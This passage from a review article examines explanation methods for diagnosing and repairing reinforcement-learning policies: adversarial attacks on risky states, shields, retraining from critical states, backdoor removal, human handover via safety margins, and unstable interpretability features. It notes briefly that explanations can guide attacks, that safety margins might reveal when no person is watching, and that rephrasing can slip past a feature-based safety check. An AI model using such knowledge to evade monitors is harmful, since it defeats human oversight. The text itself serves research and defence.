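A list of every state would be too long to read, so xSRL groups similar states and labels each group in plain English, using descriptions that the user supplies. It then draws a graph in which each node is a group and each arrow shows an action and the probability that it leads to the group at the arrow's end. This part comes from CAPS, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. xSRL adds the average reward and risk for each group. An average can hide a dangerous state. If nine states have a risk of 0.05 and a tenth has a risk of 0.9, the group's average is only 0.135.

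To look for weaknesses, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Record 500 episodes and draw the graph.
2. Mark the states where the estimated risk is above a threshold.
3. Run another 500 episodes in which an adversary replaces the agent's action in some of the marked states.
4. Draw a second graph and compare the two to see where the risk has risen.

At an attack rate of 50%, the agent's safety fell by about 72%. (Shefin and colleagues measure safety as the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely.)

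They then repaired the agent with a shield, which checks the estimated risk of each action before the agent takes it. If the risk is too high, the shield substitutes an action from a separate safety policy. The original network stays the same, but the safety policy needs training. They compared safety policies from two existing methods, AdvExRL and RRL-MF, with an agent from a third, SQRL, which learns the task and safety together. They chart the main results after repair but give no percentage to compare with the 72%. The attack did the most damage to the unrepaired agent and the least to the one with AdvExRL.

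This test favours the shield, because the attack and the shield use the same risk estimates. An attacker who found states where the estimate is too low might get past the shield. Lowering the shield's threshold blocks more dangerous actions, but it also overrides the task policy more often when nothing is wrong.

### What people learned from the map

Shefin and colleagues recruited 270 people, 30 for each combination of three kinds of explanation and three repaired agents. Participants watched videos of the agent and answered questions about what it would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also judged whether the original or the repaired agent was safer when both were attacked. The last column averages the results for the three repaired agents.

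| Explanation shown | Correct answers, unrepaired agent | Correct answers, repaired agent | Picked the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk in single states | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph alone (CAPS) | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with reward and risk (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Most of xSRL's benefit seems to come from its graph. Shefin and colleagues conclude that xSRL was the most effective explanation, but it beat the graph alone by only ten answers out of 270, which could easily be chance, and participants who saw only the graph were slightly better at picking the safer agent. The study didn't ask participants to find or repair a weakness themselves.

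### Retraining from the critical moments

Engineers can also train the policy further on the situations it handles badly, instead of adding a shield. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this by restarting training from critical moments, the approach introduced in the first section. To find those moments, it trains a second network that can replace the agent's actions with random ones. This network receives the task's usual reward plus a small bonus for each action it replaces, so it learns to keep the agent's action only when the choice matters.

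During the further training, the agent also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. Results were best when a quarter or half of the episodes started from critical states and the rest from ordinary ones. In a driving task, an older method that started every episode from a critical state lowered the score from 10.3 to 7.6.

The table compares RICE with ordinary further training by PPO, and with a version of RICE that starts from randomly chosen states instead of critical ones. In the last task, defending a computer network, scores are negative and closer to zero is better.

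| Task | Before | More PPO training | RICE, random states | RICE, critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −25.9 | −20.0 |

On the two simulated robots, choosing critical states changed scores by less than 1% compared with ordinary further training. The gains were larger in driving and network defence, though the driving scores varied widely between runs. The original policies clearly had room to improve in nominal performance. All these scores are for ordinary conditions, so they don't show whether the repaired policies were also more robust.

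RICE also has to train the second network, which ordinary retraining doesn't need. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) compares training guided by critical states with training on randomly collected data, but the two differ in settings and amount of training. None of these studies compares explanation-guided repair with plain retraining using the same total resources, so it remains unclear whether the explanation justifies the resources it requires.

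Other repairs do target an adversary. The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes one for a game in which one simulated robot confuses another with tricks such as pretending to fall. An explanation method identified the moments when these tricks worked, and hiding the opponent from the confused robot at those moments greatly increased that robot's win rate. Another method, SHINE, looks for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the agent misbehave. It then retrains the agent to ignore the trigger while trying to preserve its performance in a clean environment, so it addresses both robustness and performance.

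### Which inputs the policy is unstable to

Knowing when a policy is vulnerable doesn't tell us which parts of its input make it vulnerable. In *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz looks for pixels that an Atari agent is sensitive to throughout a game.

For each screen, the method calculates a gradient g, the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels would most quickly turn the agent away from its preferred action. It then finds the single direction that best matches all these gradients:

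G = the direction z of length 1 that maximises Σᵢ (z · gᵢ)²

G has one value for each pixel, so researchers can display it as an image. In Pong, it highlights the area where the agent's paddle moves.

To see whether a change in conditions makes the agent sensitive to different pixels, Korkmaz computes a second direction, G′, from screens recorded under the new conditions. The comparison is

Λ = Σᵢ (G′ · gᵢ)² / Σᵢ (G · gᵢ)²

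where the gradients gᵢ come from the original conditions. Λ is 1 if the two directions are the same and lower if G′ misses some of the original sensitivity. Suppose a screen has only two pixels and the original gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Then G is (1, 0). If blurring changes the direction to (0.6, 0.8), Λ is 7.76/18, or 0.43.

| Game | Λ, repeated without changes | Λ, compressed images | Λ, blurred images | Λ, one type of attack |
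|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The first column shows how much Λ varies when conditions stay the same. In Pong, two ordinary sets of games give quite different directions, so a single image of G is an incomplete diagnosis. In Freeway, the attack leaves the direction almost unchanged, while blurring changes it greatly. A tester who tried only this attack would miss the inputs that matter when the screen is blurred.

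Korkmaz also examined agents trained with the smoothness penalty. They were sensitive mainly to small, separate areas of the screen, away from the areas that most affected ordinary agents. In RoadRunner and Freeway, their sensitivity also varied more from one moment to the next. Korkmaz uses these results to support the claim in the first section that adversarially trained policies still contain non-robust features.

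The images support the claim that the sensitive areas move, but don't show that these areas are harmful. Any agent that responds to the screen must be sensitive to something, and in Pong it should be sensitive to the ball. G also shows where an agent is sensitive, but not how large a change would alter its action. An agent can have a clear G and still provably keep its action under every attack within the attack budget.

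Korkmaz suggests using the images to guide repairs, for example by changing the training environment so that the policy learns to ignore the sensitive inputs. The paper doesn't test such a repair.

### Calling a person in critical states

Engineers can also leave the policy as it is and have a person decide in the states where a mistake would be most costly. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the criticality of a moment t as

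c(t,n) = expected return under the policy − expected return if the agent acts at random for n steps, starting at t

Criticality in Pong, like VIPER's weights, peaks just before the ball reaches the paddle. Measuring it takes many simulations, which is too slow while the agent is running, so Grushin and colleagues use a quick substitute: the gap between the highest and lowest ratings the agent's network gives to the available actions.

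This substitute is often inaccurate, so they convert it into a safety margin. They measured the substitute and the actual loss at 1,000 moments for each agent and found, for each level of the substitute, a bound that the loss should stay below in 95% of cases. The safety margin is the number of random actions the agent can take before this bound exceeds a limit the user chooses. In tests on new cases, the loss stayed below the bound 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the agent and the number of random actions.

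Grushin and colleagues then checked whether the method warns of real failures in Beamrider, a shooting game. For one agent, 47% of losses came just after a moment ranked among the 5% most critical, compared with 22% for another agent. They conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the first agent's losses.

That would require a person who responds in time and rarely makes mistakes. The 47% refers to warnings one step before the loss. Four steps before the loss, under the stricter of two loss limits, the first agent's margin averaged 0.82, well below its usual 3.09. The other agent's margin averaged 0.99, about the same as its usual 0.97, so it gave no early warning.

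The person's errors can also cause losses. If a game lasts 10,000 steps and ends in one loss, the person makes 500 decisions and prevents at most 0.47 losses. If more than about one in 1,000 of those decisions were fatal, handing them over would cause more losses than it prevented.

The definition also misses cases where the policy is about to make a terrible move, because random actions would be no worse and the measured criticality is therefore low. The substitute often gives a warning anyway, because the network's ratings of the available actions still differ widely. But this may fail when the network's estimates are wrong for the whole situation. KataGo, for example, usually predicted a win with high confidence until shortly before it lost a ring of stones. If it rated most moves as winning, the ratings would differ little and no human would be called.

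Handing over decisions limits the losses from a fragile policy but does not make it more robust. An attacker who changes the policy's observations might also change the ratings that trigger the handover. Grushin and colleagues leave the effect of attacks on safety margins to future work.

*Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool that shows the person, along with a warning, small changes to the screen that would lead the agent to choose a different action. In one example from the game Beamrider, removing an obstacle on the left sensibly made the agent move left. In another, changing the displayed sector number made it favour a move more strongly, although the number poses no threat. The researchers haven't yet tested whether these displays help people make better decisions.

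To make the displayed changes meaningful, Woods and colleagues trained the agent to react less sharply to its input. An attacker then needed changes 1.81 times as large to shift the agent's decisions by the same amount. The agent's average score was 1.5% lower than the original network's (9,135 compared with 9,274). They didn't report scores under attack, so the gain in robust performance is unknown.

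### Help for attackers

Attackers can use explanations too. Cheng and colleagues report in their survey that attacks guided by more faithful explanations do more damage, so better interpretability tools can make attacks more dangerous. Safety margins might also reveal when no person is watching.

Developers have an advantage because they can look for weaknesses before releasing a policy and restrict access to detailed explanations afterwards. Finding weaknesses early helps only if they can repair them, which proved difficult with KataGo's misjudgement of rings. Keeping explanations secret is weak protection by itself, because many attacks don't require them.

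### Explanations that don't match the policy

An unfaithful explanation could lead engineers to repair the wrong thing. Shefin and colleagues checked how often their graphs correctly predicted the agent's actions. The graphs were correct 63.4% of the time for the original agent in ordinary conditions, 42.8% for the original agent under attack, and between 31.7% and 34.3% for the three repaired agents. They were therefore least accurate for the repaired agents, which engineers would want to check before use.

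The paper's introduction reports an error below 33.5% in the graphs' risk estimates, but its detailed results show this for only one of the five agents. For the other four, the error was between 43.1% and 62.8%.

Some explanations don't use the policy's network. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a language model reads recordings of an agent's behaviour, identifies the critical states and gives a reason for each choice. This avoids training an extra network. However, the reasons describe the game and the agent's visible behaviour, so they may not match the computation that produced the actions.

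Researchers can check an explanation by changing something and measuring the result. Grushin and colleagues substituted random actions to measure criticality, and Sandmann and colleagues steered Leela's network. The channels that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo's network are less certain because they reported no such test. A readable policy avoids this uncertainty because people read the same rules that determine its actions.

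### Explanations that change under small perturbations

An explanation can be accurate for one input and misleading for a slightly different one. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested this on replacement networks, which imitate part of a language model using features that people can label. Some were sparse autoencoders, and others were transcoders, which reproduce the output of a processing step within a layer.

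Researchers replaced words in a sentence with synonyms, or had a language model rephrase it, and compared the 20 most active features before and after. With a single synonym, roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 stayed the same on average, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. With a full rephrasing, only about 5 to 14 did. In one example, the features for a sentence about growing a pathogen changed to features about workplace culture, so a safety check based on these features would block the original sentence and allow the rephrased one.

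A change in the features doesn't always mean that the explanation is wrong, since the model itself may have changed its behaviour. GPT-2, one of the models tested, predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-synonym changes. Stable features don't show that the explanation is right either, because a replacement network that always activated the same features would be perfectly stable and reveal nothing about the model.

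Ladner and Althoff therefore certify an interpretation only after proving that, for every input in a stated neighbourhood, the replacement's output stays within a small distance δ of the output it imitates and the features that support the interpretation stay active. They adapted software for verifying neural networks to calculate guaranteed limits on both.

For the sparse autoencoder at GPT-2's layer 1, the software proved that no value was off by more than 1, about as much as the model's own activations varied under the same perturbations. The errors grew in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features can still be meaningfully interpreted. Training the layer-6 autoencoder for verification cut the guaranteed limit on its error by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were guaranteed to stay in the top 20.

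These guarantees cover one layer at a time. Certifying an interpretation of the whole model would require each layer's verified range of outputs to fit inside the neighbourhood verified for the next layer. The neighbourhoods are still too small for this, by a factor of about five at layer 6 of GPT-2.

The study covers language models, where replacing a word with a synonym is a natural small change. A similar test for a robot policy would be to alter its camera images or joint readings slightly and check whether the same features stay active whenever the robot's action stays the same.
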